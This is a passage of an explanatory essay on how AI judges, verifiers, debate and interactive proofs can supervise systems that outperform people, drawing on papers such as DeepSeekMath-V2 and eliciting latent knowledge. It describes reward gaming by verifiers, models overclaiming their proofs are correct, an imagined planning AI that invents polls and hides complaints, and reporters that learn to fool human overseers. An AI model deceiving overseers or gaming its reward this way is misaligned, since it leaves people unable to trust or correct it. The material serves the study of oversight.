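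OpenAI has since introduced an automatic reviewer that checks every proposed change to the company's code. It chose to let the reviewer miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. If a reviewer supplied the reward in training, any flaws it invented would affect the reward directly, because a training program has no such way to drop a bad reviewer.

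### Experts as the comparison

Specialists in their own fields are harder to beat than contractors. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested specialists on long research reports that AI agents had written by searching and combining many sources. The specialists were PhD-level researchers with peer-reviewed publications in the area, and they chose the reports they felt most confident about. They decided whether the scientific literature supported individual claims. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, mostly sentences altered to contain an error, such as reversed cause and effect or a dropped qualification. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

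The specialists got 60.8% of the test claims right. An AI agent that could search the web got about 73% right, based on the breakdown that Huang and colleagues give. The specialists and the agent were both right on 45% of the claims and both wrong on 11%, so they agreed on at most 56%. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been 55%. A developer who had treated the specialists' labels as the truth would have concluded that the agent was right little more than half the time.

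The specialists then reviewed the claims on which they and the agent disagreed. They could see the agent's evidence and change their verdicts, which raised their accuracy to about 80%. They changed their verdict 80% of the time when the agent was right, and kept it 83% of the time when the agent was wrong. Two more rounds with stronger agents raised their accuracy to 90.9%. So the specialists were much better at settling a dispute with the agent than at checking a claim on their own. The first review corrected none of the claims that both the specialist and the agent had got wrong, because it covered only disagreements.

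The test's design probably makes the specialists look worse than they are. Of the 143 test claims, 120 contained a planted error, so someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%. The specialists' main weakness was presumably that they trusted claims too readily. An overly suspicious agent would have scored well, because there were few true claims for it to wrongly reject.

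On the full set of test claims, most of which were not planted, the best version of Huang and colleagues' agent matched 87.2% of the final labels and showed no sign of rejecting too many claims. But this agent had taken part in the disputes that produced those labels, so the figure partly measures its agreement with itself. Its practical advantage is clearer. Experts spent more than 400 hours labelling 944 claims, while a version of the agent that runs on an older model, GPT-4.1, costs about $1.16 per claim and matched 83.4% of the labels.

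Huang and colleagues also applied the agent to SciFact, an older collection of labelled scientific claims. The agent's answers matched 84.6% of the labels. They then examined the mismatches, attributed many of them to problems with the labels, and raised the agent's estimated accuracy to 94.7%. Checking only the disagreements biases such an estimate upwards, because it misses the cases where the agent and the label make the same mistake.

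*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) guards against this better in its comparison of two AI judges, JEV and GPT-6 Astra. A human reviewer who could not see the original labels checked every item on which either judge had disagreed with the label, and a sample on which both had agreed with it. On one set of questions, the judges differed in 69 cases, and the reviewer sided with GPT-6 in 57 of them and with JEV in one. The original labels had slightly understated GPT-6's lead.

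The evidence on AI graders is less favourable for mathematical proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. A grader built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people 98.9% of the time when it only had to decide whether a final answer matched the answer key. Another version graded whole proofs using a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its average scores for 14 models correlated with the experts' scores at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones.

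Graders did far worse on single proofs without a reference solution. The best of five models put a proof in the same category as the experts (correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect) only 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Averages hide these errors because a grader may be too harsh on one proof and too generous on the next.

Random errors may also average out over a training run, but systematic errors do not. Luong and colleagues found that their grader sometimes missed high-level mistakes in logic and marked down proofs that were correct but unconventional. A policy trained on these grades could learn to avoid unconventional proofs. The test used models from 2025, and current ones may be better. But it treated the experts' grades as correct, so it could not have shown any grader to be more accurate than the experts. Luong and colleagues think their grader may notice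 details that people overlook, but they did not measure how often this happens.

Graders depend heavily on having a worked solution. *RefGrader* (2025) also found that graders did substantially better when they could compare a proof with several candidate solutions. For an unsolved problem, graders have no established solution to consult.

Some disagreements between AI judges and experts are about standards. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared seven AI judges with experts on university-level proofs and found the judges much too generous in combinatorics. In complex analysis, two of them scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did, because they penalised skipping routine steps that the experts knew would work. Requiring those steps is wrong by the conventions of the field, though it might be right for a student's homework.

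The graders' clearest advantage is cost. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap, openly available models did as well as leading ones at deciding whether a proof should pass, for 1 to 10% of the price. A developer can therefore afford many verdicts on the same proof. Requiring every verdict to be favourable lets fewer bad proofs through, while using a majority vote rejects fewer good ones.

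Experts who grade proofs may also benefit from AI help, as programmers did. The graders for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of proofs written by language models, said that an AI summary of possible problems made them faster and more accurate. This is their own impression, and it does not show that the AI could have graded the proofs without them.

### How DeepSeek replaced its expert labels

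The Chinese company DeepSeek has gone further and stopped using expert grades partway through training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which a proof-checking program cannot verify. An AI judge, called a verifier, provided the reward. It read a problem and a proof, wrote an analysis of any flaws, and scored the proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw.

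To train the verifier, DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random selection. The verifier then trained by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where $s'$ is the verifier's score and $s$ is the mathematicians' score. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 therefore earns 0.5.

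This reward does not depend on whether the flaws described in the analysis exist. Suppose a proof divides by $x - 1$ without ruling out $x = 1$, and the experts gave it 0. A verifier could miss this error, object to a correct step instead, give the proof 0 and receive the full reward. It would have learned to recognise bad proofs without learning what is wrong with them, and anyone who used its analysis to repair the proof would work on the wrong step.

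Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge, the *meta-verifier*, to assess the analyses. Mathematicians scored a set of them at 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported flaws were real and justified the verifier's score. The meta-verifier learned to predict these scores, and its own score $R_{\text{meta}}$ became part of the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

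The verifier now gets a reward of $1 \times 1 \times 0 = 0$ if it wrongly faults a step and the meta-verifier detects the error. On proofs that DeepSeek set aside for testing, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and it predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before.

However, the meta-verifier produced those quality scores, and the verifier had been trained to get high scores from it. Some of the increase may therefore come from analyses that score higher without being more accurate. Scores from mathematicians on the same analyses would have settled this, but Shao and colleagues do not report any. The original loophole also remains in the meta-verifier's own training, because its reward depends on the score it gives and not on whether its reasons for that score are true. This matters less, because only the score enters the verifier's reward.

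The model that writes the proofs also had to assess its own work. Its reward, if it followed the format, was

$$R = 0.76\, R_Y + 0.24\, R_Z$$

where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof and $R_Z$ is high if the self-assessment matches that score and gives good reasons. A model that writes a worthless proof and correctly says why can earn 0.24, while one that claims the proof is perfect earns nothing. Before this change, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find mistakes in them.

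As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labelled examples to keep up. Mathematicians were taking longer and longer to provide them. DeepSeek first gave them the verifier's analyses as a starting point, and then automated the labels altogether. For each new proof:

1. The verifier writes $n$ separate analyses.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes $m$ separate checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
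3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a valid objection, it gets a 1. In any other case, DeepSeek discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose $n = 16$, $m = 5$ and $k = 2$, and 13 analyses give a proof a 1, one gives it 0.5 and two give it 0. A majority vote would pass the proof. Under DeepSeek's rule, the proof gets a 0 if at least three of the five checks support each of the two analyses that gave it 0. If the checks support only one of those two, the proof gets no automatic label. If they reject all three objections, it gets a 1. The rule takes the lowest score because a single real flaw ruins a proof, and it relies on the checks to remove invented flaws. Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one.

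Repetition helps when the verifier detects a flaw only some of the time. If each analysis has a 20% chance of catching it, and the analyses are independent, at least one of 16 will catch it 97% of the time. But all the analyses come from the same model. If that model never detects a certain kind of error, every analysis would miss it, however many were run, and the proof would get a 1. Training on that label would then teach the verifier to rate such proofs as correct.

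In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues describe their check of these labels in one sentence, which says that the labels "aligned well with expert judgments". They do not report how many labels the experts looked at, how often the experts agreed with them, or what values of $n$, $m$ and $k$ they used. A reader cannot tell whether the checks would have found a type of flaw that the verifier misses in one proof out of 100. Even if the experts agreed with the labels, that would only show that the labels were about as good as the experts' own judgments, not that they were better.

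The finished model's results are some indirect evidence that the labels were good. With a great deal of computation for each problem, the model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, and every proof that completely solved its problem had passed all 64 of the model's own checks. This evidence covers only a few dozen contest problems, and DeepSeek selected the proofs that the model itself rated highest.

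Those mathematicians could still judge the proofs, including ones for problems that take strong competitors hours to solve. DeepSeek stopped using human labels because experts could not keep up with the number of new proofs. By the earlier definition, the labels were irreproducible by volume rather than by skill, so an outside group of mathematicians could still grade a random sample and publish how often the automatic labels were wrong.

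## What the reward should measure when no person can state it

DeepSeek's mathematicians graded proofs to a shared standard, under which a proof with a fatal flaw got a 0. Many tasks have no such standard, so developers have to decide what a score should measure before they can ask whether an AI judge got it right. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a contract of several thousand pages written by an AI system. Suppose an AI judge gives the contract 7 out of 10, and no lawyer has read all of it. Whether 7 is the right score depends on which of at least four things the developer wants it to measure.

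### Four possible targets

The score could stand for the verdict an unaided person would give, such as a commercial lawyer working for a day. The 7 is then correct if that lawyer would also give a 7. Ordinary RLHF has this target, and a developer can easily find errors by hiring a lawyer for a day and comparing the scores. But the lawyer might read only 200 pages. If a clause on page 2,900 lets the supplier triple its prices, the correct score by this definition doesn't reflect it, so training doesn't discourage the policy from including such clauses.

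Casper and colleagues count this among the fundamental problems of RLHF. They argue that people give poor feedback on hard tasks even with full information and plenty of time, and that this will get worse with systems that outperform people, because people's errors in judging such systems will be complex. They cite the missed errors in summaries, as well as programmers who overlooked security holes that an AI assistant had introduced. These examples show that people make many errors on moderately hard tasks, but not whether the errors follow a pattern that a developer could correct for. Some probably do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests, for example, that tired raters may fall back on the rule that longer answers are better.

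A second option is the verdict the lawyer would give after understanding every clause and thinking for as long as necessary. This lawyer would object to page 2,900. But no such lawyer exists, so people can only discover errors indirectly, for instance when a real lawyer changes the score after seeing the clause. This target gives no single verdict where informed people would still disagree, as the psychiatrists did about boundaries, or where their conclusions depend on the order in which they learned things.

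The score could also measure a fact about the world, such as whether any clause lets the supplier raise prices by more than 5%. The label is correct if it matches the fact, whatever anyone believes. Anyone who can observe the fact can notice an error, and some facts become easier to observe later, for example when a court rules on the contract. However, facts can establish how much risk the client is taking on, but not how much risk is worth accepting for a lower price. Developers also tend to learn the facts from people's judgements, so they may end up training on those judgements instead of the facts.

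Finally, the score could measure how well the contract follows written principles as an AI judge applies them, as in Constitutional AI. One principle might be that the contract should treat both parties fairly. If the judge's label is correct by definition, the judge can never be wrong. Errors are possible only if a correct label is one that matches what the principle implies, which presumably means what the people who wrote it would conclude if they understood the contract. The principle is then a guide to their informed verdict.

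People can read the principles and check how a judge applied them to a short text, but they cannot do this for thousands of pages. Principles can also conflict. Constitutional AI picked a principle at random for each comparison, so the same two answers could get different labels depending on which one was picked.

### The verdict of a fully informed judge

Google DeepMind adopted a version of the informed verdict as its standard for *amplified oversight*, its term for using AI to help people supervise systems that outperform them. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the feedback should be as good as the feedback a person could give if they "understood all of the reasons that the AI system produced that output" and had "unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision".

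The first condition requires the judge to know even the reasons that the AI system cannot put into words. Google DeepMind counts any factor in the system or its training that affected the output as a reason. It is enough that researchers could train a simple classifier to detect the factor in the system's internal activity. For example, a model might write long clauses because raters once rewarded length, and a judge who met the condition would know this even if the model could not report it. However, most of the proposed methods rely on AI systems explaining or arguing for their outputs, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that some reasons may have no short description in language. They may come from statistical patterns across a very large dataset, or from concepts that people would have to learn by experience.

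A judge who knows all of the system's reasons may still not know the truth. Suppose an AI system designs a new chemical compound that turns out to be destructive in a way the system did not foresee. A judge who understood its reasons would not learn of the danger from them and might approve, so a label could meet the standard and still reward something harmful. Google DeepMind classifies such cases as mistakes rather than misalignment, and expects to handle them by other means, such as staged testing.

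The second condition assumes that there is a correct decision to reach through reflection. If a lawyer needs a month to work out how two clauses interact, more time to reflect will help. It is less clear how reflection would help the psychiatrists. The standard describes one person's feedback, so Expert A and Expert C could both meet it and still give the same response a 4 and a 2. A developer would have to decide whose reflection counts, with no guidance from the standard.

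Nobody can carry out unlimited reflection, so someone has to estimate where it would lead. If an AI system makes the estimate, people may find it hard to object. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes an imaginary AI system that helps plan a city and decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout. It knows that most people would dislike the plan, but believes they would agree "if they knew better". So it persuades the planners, invents polls showing public support and hides the complaints.

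Google DeepMind presents this as an example of misalignment, and the deception makes it easy to condemn. A system that held the same belief but was honest about it would be harder to judge. If its reward measures what people would say if they knew better, their actual objections are only weak evidence that it is wrong, because the people objecting do not know better. The best protection is probably to require that real people be persuaded once they have heard the reasons. In the contract example, a second AI system would point to a few problematic lines, and a lawyer would decide whether they were a real flaw. This only partly tests the standard, since the lawyer hears only the reasons that someone thought to mention.

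### Two rewards that fit the same labels

Suppose a developer chooses a fact as the target, namely whether a contract is free of hidden price increases. Lawyers can label short contracts correctly, so the developer trains a judge on those. Let $S$ be the set of contracts that lawyers can label correctly, and consider two reward functions:

$$r_1(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if contract } x \text{ contains no hidden price increase} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

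$$r_2(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a lawyer with one day would find no price increase in } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The two functions give the same reward for every contract in $S$. A judge that has learned either one will match every label, including those on short contracts the developer set aside for testing. More labels from $S$ would not distinguish the functions. But on a contract of several thousand pages, $r_1$ penalises a hidden price increase, while $r_2$ rewards hiding it well. This is an *identification problem*, meaning that the available data fit more than one answer and cannot show which is right.

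Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of labels, and most of them are too strange to worry about. For example, a judge could follow $r_1$ up to page 500 and then do the opposite, but nothing in training would push it towards this. $r_2$ is a more serious concern, because the labels are lawyers' reports of what they found.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a version of this problem in which an AI system guards a diamond by controlling a vault fitted with machinery and a camera. Its predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge only the predicted footage. One sequence might stop a thief, and another might let the thief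 swap the diamond for a convincing fake. In both cases, the camera would show what looks like the diamond on its pedestal.

To predict the footage of the fake correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the swap somewhere in its internal state. Christiano and colleagues want to train a *reporter*, an added component that reads this internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can provide correct answers when a weak AI system operates the vault, because its actions are simple and its attempts at tampering are obvious. Training on those answers could produce either of two reporters:

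- A *direct translator* takes what the predictor has represented about the diamond and expresses it in terms that people use.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and gives that as the answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator both answer all the training questions correctly. When the thief leaves a fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there. Using the human simulator as a reward would encourage the system to fool people, which was the original problem.

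Human mistakes in the training answers give the human simulator an advantage. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong because the footage misled people. A perfect human simulator would reproduce those 100 wrong answers and a direct translator would not, so the simulator would score higher in training.

Getting labels from people who know more would rule out some bad reporters, but not all of them. Christiano and colleagues imagine a human operator who tampers with the vault and then labels the result. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator uses number 9, but an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitated this observer would get the wrong answer. A reporter that imitated an ideal observer who checks all 100 weaknesses would match every label, but it would still fail if the AI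 system used a weakness based on physics that people do not understand.

AI assistants could teach people the physics, but Christiano and colleagues argue that even if the assistants were completely honest, explaining everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training it. A reporter could then imitate people who know only as much as the available computation could teach them. Any attempt to approximate the informed verdict with better-informed raters has the same problem. As raters learn more, they can label more cases correctly, but a judge that imitates them may still fail on the rest.

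These are arguments about what could happen. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails, because they want methods that work in the worst case. They also think it plausible that training would produce a direct translator, since the predictor already represents what is going on and the reporter would only have to put it into words. Which reporter a real system would learn is an empirical question, and we cannot answer it from the labels alone.

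One way to make progress is to use information other than labels. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest on this problem, describes a strategy that uses two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ between them. This would rule out a pure human simulator but would not guarantee honesty, because a reporter's answers could also differ for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

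### Correcting for what people believed

A developer could also keep the flawed labels and interpret them more carefully. Raters approved of the robotic hand that hovered in front of an object because they thought it was grasping the object. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what people believe an AI system did and assigning their feedback to that behaviour. The raters' approval would then count in favour of grasping.

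They assume that people care about certain features of what an AI system does, and that each feature adds to or subtracts from the overall value. Let $\xi$ be a complete record of the system's behaviour, $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ the extent to which feature $\omega$ is really present in it, and $R_\omega$ how much the person values that feature. The true value of the behaviour, or *return*, is

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega$$

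The person makes an observation $o$, which could be a video or the full record, and forms beliefs about the features. If $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is the extent to which they believe feature $\omega$ is present, their feedback is

$$G_O(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega$$

Both equations use the same values $R_\omega$. If a developer knows what the person believed when giving each piece of feedback, the developer may be able to infer these values from the feedback and then use the first equation to calculate the true return, even for behaviour that the person misjudged.

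In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person rates pieces of code for which four features matter. The table below shows a shortened version, with ratings added to make the calculation concrete. The middle columns show which features the person believes are present.

| Code | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
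| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

C shows that validity is worth 3, so a syntax error must be worth −2 and simplicity 1. But C contains a security vulnerability that the person missed. They do not believe that any of the three pieces has one, so the ratings fit any value for vulnerabilities, including +100. A developer who inferred the person's values from this feedback could reward insecure code.

Suppose the person also rates a fourth piece of code, D, which has the same true features as C, but this time notices the vulnerability and gives a rating of −3. Since validity is worth 3, a vulnerability must be worth −6. The true return of C is therefore also −3, even though the person rated it 3. The person never corrected the mistake about C, but the developer could, because the developer knew that the person had seen the vulnerability in D and missed it in C. Someone who did not know this would see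 only two equivalent pieces of code, one rated 3 and the other −3.

Lang and Forré describe exactly what the feedback leaves undetermined. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the function that turns a set of values into ratings, as in the second equation, and $\Lambda$ the function that turns values into true returns, as in the first. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the values that the developer considers possible, which Lang and Forré require to form a linear space. The remaining *ambiguity* is

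$$\text{Amb} = \Lambda\left(\ker(\mathcal{E}) \cap \mathcal{V}\right)$$

The kernel of $\mathcal{E}$, $\ker(\mathcal{E})$, contains every change to the values that leaves all the ratings the same. Before D, this included any change to the value of a vulnerability. Applying $\Lambda$ to a change in the kernel gives its effect on the true returns. If that effect is zero, the change is harmless.

Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when the ambiguity is zero, so that the feedback determines the true return of every possible behaviour. A sufficient condition is that every behaviour's true features can be written as a weighted sum of feature combinations that the person has believed in:

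$$\lambda(\xi) = \sum_{o} Z_{\xi o}\, \epsilon(o)$$

where the weights $Z_{\xi o}$ are any numbers. For C, it is enough to use D's believed features with a weight of 1. Prior knowledge can sometimes replace an observation. If the developer already knew that a vulnerability was three times as bad as a syntax error, A, B and C would be enough to give −6.

Completeness only requires people to have recognised enough combinations of the relevant features somewhere, even if they misjudge some behaviour and never see other kinds. This is encouraging for scalable oversight, because people might reveal their values on simple cases and a developer could apply those values to cases that nobody can judge.

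However, the developer has to know the true features $\lambda$ as well as the person's beliefs $\epsilon$. Someone has to know that C contains a vulnerability before they can correct a rating that overlooks it, and nobody could supply that fact for code that no person can evaluate. The theory also assumes that people's values add up feature by feature, and its main version assumes that people can express those values as exact numbers.

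Lang and Forré show that an inexact belief model is enough if it can represent every combination of true returns and feedback that the exact one allows, and if its ambiguity is also zero. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, because researchers have had some success translating these representations into concepts that people recognise. They present this idea as preliminary and do not test it. It also depends on the AI model's representations capturing both what really happened and what the person believed, and on researchers being able to tell the two apart, which is close to the problem of finding a direct translator.

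### Whether people have the last word on values

In Lang and Forré's theory, people supply the values, but the facts may come from elsewhere. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) make a related argument for combining people and AI judges in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They expect AI judges to become better than people at many kinds of evaluation, but think people will keep a special authority over values.

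On facts, Jain and colleagues propose giving each question to whoever is more likely to answer it correctly. They tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI judge that could search the web correctly labelled 87.7% of the sentences as accurate or inaccurate. Crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. The judge answered up to 50 times per sentence, and they measured its confidence by the share of answers that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the judge was right only 60.5% of the time, while the crowdworkers' majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdict for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the crowdworkers could also see the evidence the judge had found, without its conclusions.

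The first gain, of 1.6 points, may be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold after seeing which thresholds worked best on the same sentences. The labels treated as correct also came from other, more careful human raters, so any mistake they made could cause a judge's correct answer to be marked wrong. But the experiment shows that a judge can be better than people overall and still benefit from their help, if it can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

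Jain and colleagues see values as different, describing human preferences as a "slice" of data where people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI. They argue that AI systems may get good at predicting what people want, but probably not in completely new situations unless someone consults people.

One published objection is that people are too inconsistent for this. Even in calm conditions, their conclusions can change with the wording of an argument or the books they happen to have read. More time and better information may not help, because there may be no single accurate answer to find. Some people also regard their quick reactions as part of what they value, not as errors to be removed by reflection. On this view, AI systems should learn an account of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement, and developers should not treat any one procedure for consulting people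 as the standard.

The proposal's defenders accept that "accurate" is a misleading word here. They claim that something is a human value only if people hold it, not that a random group of people can describe its values well or work out what they imply. If nobody would endorse an action even in the best conditions for judging it, the action does not reflect human values. The critic agrees that people are the source of information about human values, so the dispute is about how to get that information and how often to ask.

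The critic also argues that a committee of people is a physical system, which a capable enough AI could predict. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet, and real meetings give the AI more opportunity to manipulate the members. The defenders reply that someone would have to check the predictions by asking real people, and would have to keep checking because people's values change.

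The defenders are right that checks are needed, but checks can only cover questions that a committee can consider. A predictor could match the committee on all of those and fail on others. Even perfect predictions would not be enough if the committee lacked important facts. Suppose its members had to decide whether to reward the vault system after seeing footage of a diamond on its pedestal. If the diamond were a fake, they would still say yes, and an AI that predicted their decision perfectly would reward the theft despite representing their values correctly. It would instead have to predict what they would decide if they knew about the swap, so the reward would again depend on the informed verdict.

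Christiano and colleagues suggest approximating that verdict using only plain facts. An AI system predicts several possible futures and honestly answers simple questions about them, such as whether a person is safe and has eaten. The person uses the answers to choose the possible version of themselves, a day from now, whom they would most trust to decide for them. That future self then chooses a successor in the same way, with the AI predicting the choice, and this continues for a long time. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

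Each person in the chain judges only what happens over the next day, so nobody has to answer a question about values that is beyond them. Christiano and colleagues hope that AI could keep people safe and preserve their options until they are ready to decide. They do not expect it to predict distant choices in detail. Small errors could add up over many steps, but they point out that people already run this risk through daily choices that affect who they become.

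Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who watches a ten-second advert designed by a brilliant marketer who only wants there to be more paperclips. Five years later, after what seems like normal reflection, this person decides to devote their life to making paperclips. They could examine every step of their reasoning and find nothing wrong.

Christiano and colleagues tentatively propose comparing many possible futures that the person would have considered equally good in advance. If the person ends up loving paperclips after one advert but not after hundreds of others, the AI should discount that conclusion. The method assumes that unusual conclusions are suspect, which is not always true. If people reasoned well in normal air but slowly lost their minds in most other mixtures of gases, a comparison across all the mixtures would favour the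 conclusions of people who had lost their minds. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give more weight to conditions similar to those people are adapted to. Somebody still has to decide what those conditions are, and whether they include years of discussing ethics with an AI system.

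## Checking a judgement without repeating the work behind it

Once a developer has decided what a reward should measure, someone still has to check whether a particular score is right. People can check the factors of a number by multiplying them, but few judgements are so easy to check. If an AI judge reports that a contract of several thousand pages is fair, the obvious check is to redo the analysis, which nobody has time for. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied such situations as *interactive proofs*, in which a weak *verifier* questions a powerful *prover* that it does not trust.

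An interactive proof is *complete* if an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It is *sound* if no prover, however capable, can convince the verifier of a false one except with small probability. The verifier can reduce that probability by repeating the procedure. If the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 1/3 in one run, the chance of accepting it in all of 13 independent runs is less than one in a million.

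### A dispute about 1,024 numbers

Suppose two AI systems disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers. One, the claimant, says the total is 50,000. The other, the challenger, says this is wrong. The judge is a person who will do a few sums but will not add up the whole list.

1. The claimant states a subtotal for each half of the list, such as 24,000 and 26,000. The judge checks that they add up to 50,000.
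2. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too. The challenger picks the half that it says is wrong.
3. The claimant splits that half into two groups of 256 and states their subtotals. The judge checks the addition, the challenger picks again, and so on.
4. After ten halvings, one number remains, and the claimant has already said what it is. The judge looks at the list. If the claimant was right about that number, it wins, and otherwise the challenger wins.

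The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number, whereas adding up the whole list takes 1,023 additions. A list of about a million numbers would need only ten more rounds.

If the total is correct, the claimant can state true subtotals throughout, and no choice of halves will lead to a false number. If the total is wrong, a challenger that knows the true subtotals can always pick a half whose stated subtotal is false, and repeat this until it reaches a single false number.

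The judge depends heavily on the challenger because a dishonest claimant can put its entire error into one number. A judge who picked halves at random would then reach that number only once in 1,024 attempts.

### What debate can settle in theory

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way of supervising AI systems. Two systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, who decides the winner. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, summarise the main theoretical result as

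$$\text{DEBATE} = \text{PSPACE}$$

The left-hand side is the set of problems a judge can settle by debate in polynomial time, meaning that the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the set of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE contains many problems that no one could solve in polynomial time, although nobody has proved it.

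A chess example shows how a judge can settle a claim they could not work out themselves. Suppose the claimant says that White can force checkmate within 50 moves from a given position. The claimant plays White, the challenger plays Black, and the judge checks whether the moves are legal and whether White delivers mate in time. If both sides play perfectly, a judge who knows only the rules can tell from the result whether the claim is true.

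The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that one of them argues for the correct answer. Real AI systems may not meet either assumption. A claimant that plays imperfectly can lose the chess game even though White could have forced mate, and if neither system argues for the truth, no one will point out the error to the judge. Experiments are needed to show whether training produces debaters that behave as the theorem requires.

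The judge may need two debaters when the answer depends on human judgement. A classical theorem shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but the usual proof turns the whole computation into algebra, which requires a formula for every step. No one can write a formula for whether a lawyer would find a clause fair. Researchers instead represent such answers as an *oracle*, a box that answers questions without revealing how. Guan and colleagues explain that the debate result holds for every oracle, but the classical theorem does not. In a debate about the contract, the final look-up could therefore be a question to a lawyer about a single clause.

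### What an honest debater has to compute

Assuming unlimited computing power overlooks the fact that defending a true claim may take far more work than making it. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced *doubly-efficient debate* for claims about the result of a computation that an AI system could feasibly carry out, including steps where it consults a person. The computation an honest debater needs then grows only polynomially, and the judge examines only the disputed step.

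People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so one version of the protocol uses probabilities. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes it in full. At each step, the claimant states a probability, such as 0.7 that a reviewer would call a clause unfair. The two debaters then combine secret random numbers to decide whether the answer at this step is yes or no, so that neither can control it. The challenger can stop the debate at any step by objecting to the stated probability. The judge then collects fresh answers to that one question, and the claimant loses if their average is too far from the stated probability. If the challenger never objects, the last answer becomes the verdict.

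The number of fresh answers needed does not grow with the length of the computation, but it does grow with the square of the verdict's sensitivity to errors in the stated probabilities. Suppose errors of one percentage point could move the probability of a yes verdict by at most one point. The version that Holland and colleagues describe then allows a difference of only 1/600 between the stated probability and the average, and the judge needs about 20 million answers to settle one dispute. The constants in such proofs are often larger than necessary, but "efficient" here refers to how the work grows, and the amount of human work could still be impractical.

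An honest challenger may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Guan and colleagues credit a 2020 post by Barnes with describing this *obfuscated arguments problem*. For example, suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two 300-digit primes. Quick tests can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest claimant still argues that it is prime, saying that there is no factor in the lower half of the range of candidates and none in the upper half. One of these statements is false, but the challenger cannot practically tell which.

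Narrowing the whole range to a single candidate takes about 1,000 halvings. A challenger that guesses each time will almost certainly end up at a number that is not a factor, so the claimant will win, even if it does not know where the factor is either. In this case, the challenger could show the judge one of the quick tests, but a dispute about a research plan may have no equivalent test. The judge also cannot reject every argument in which the challenger fails to find a flaw, because that would mean rejecting correct arguments.

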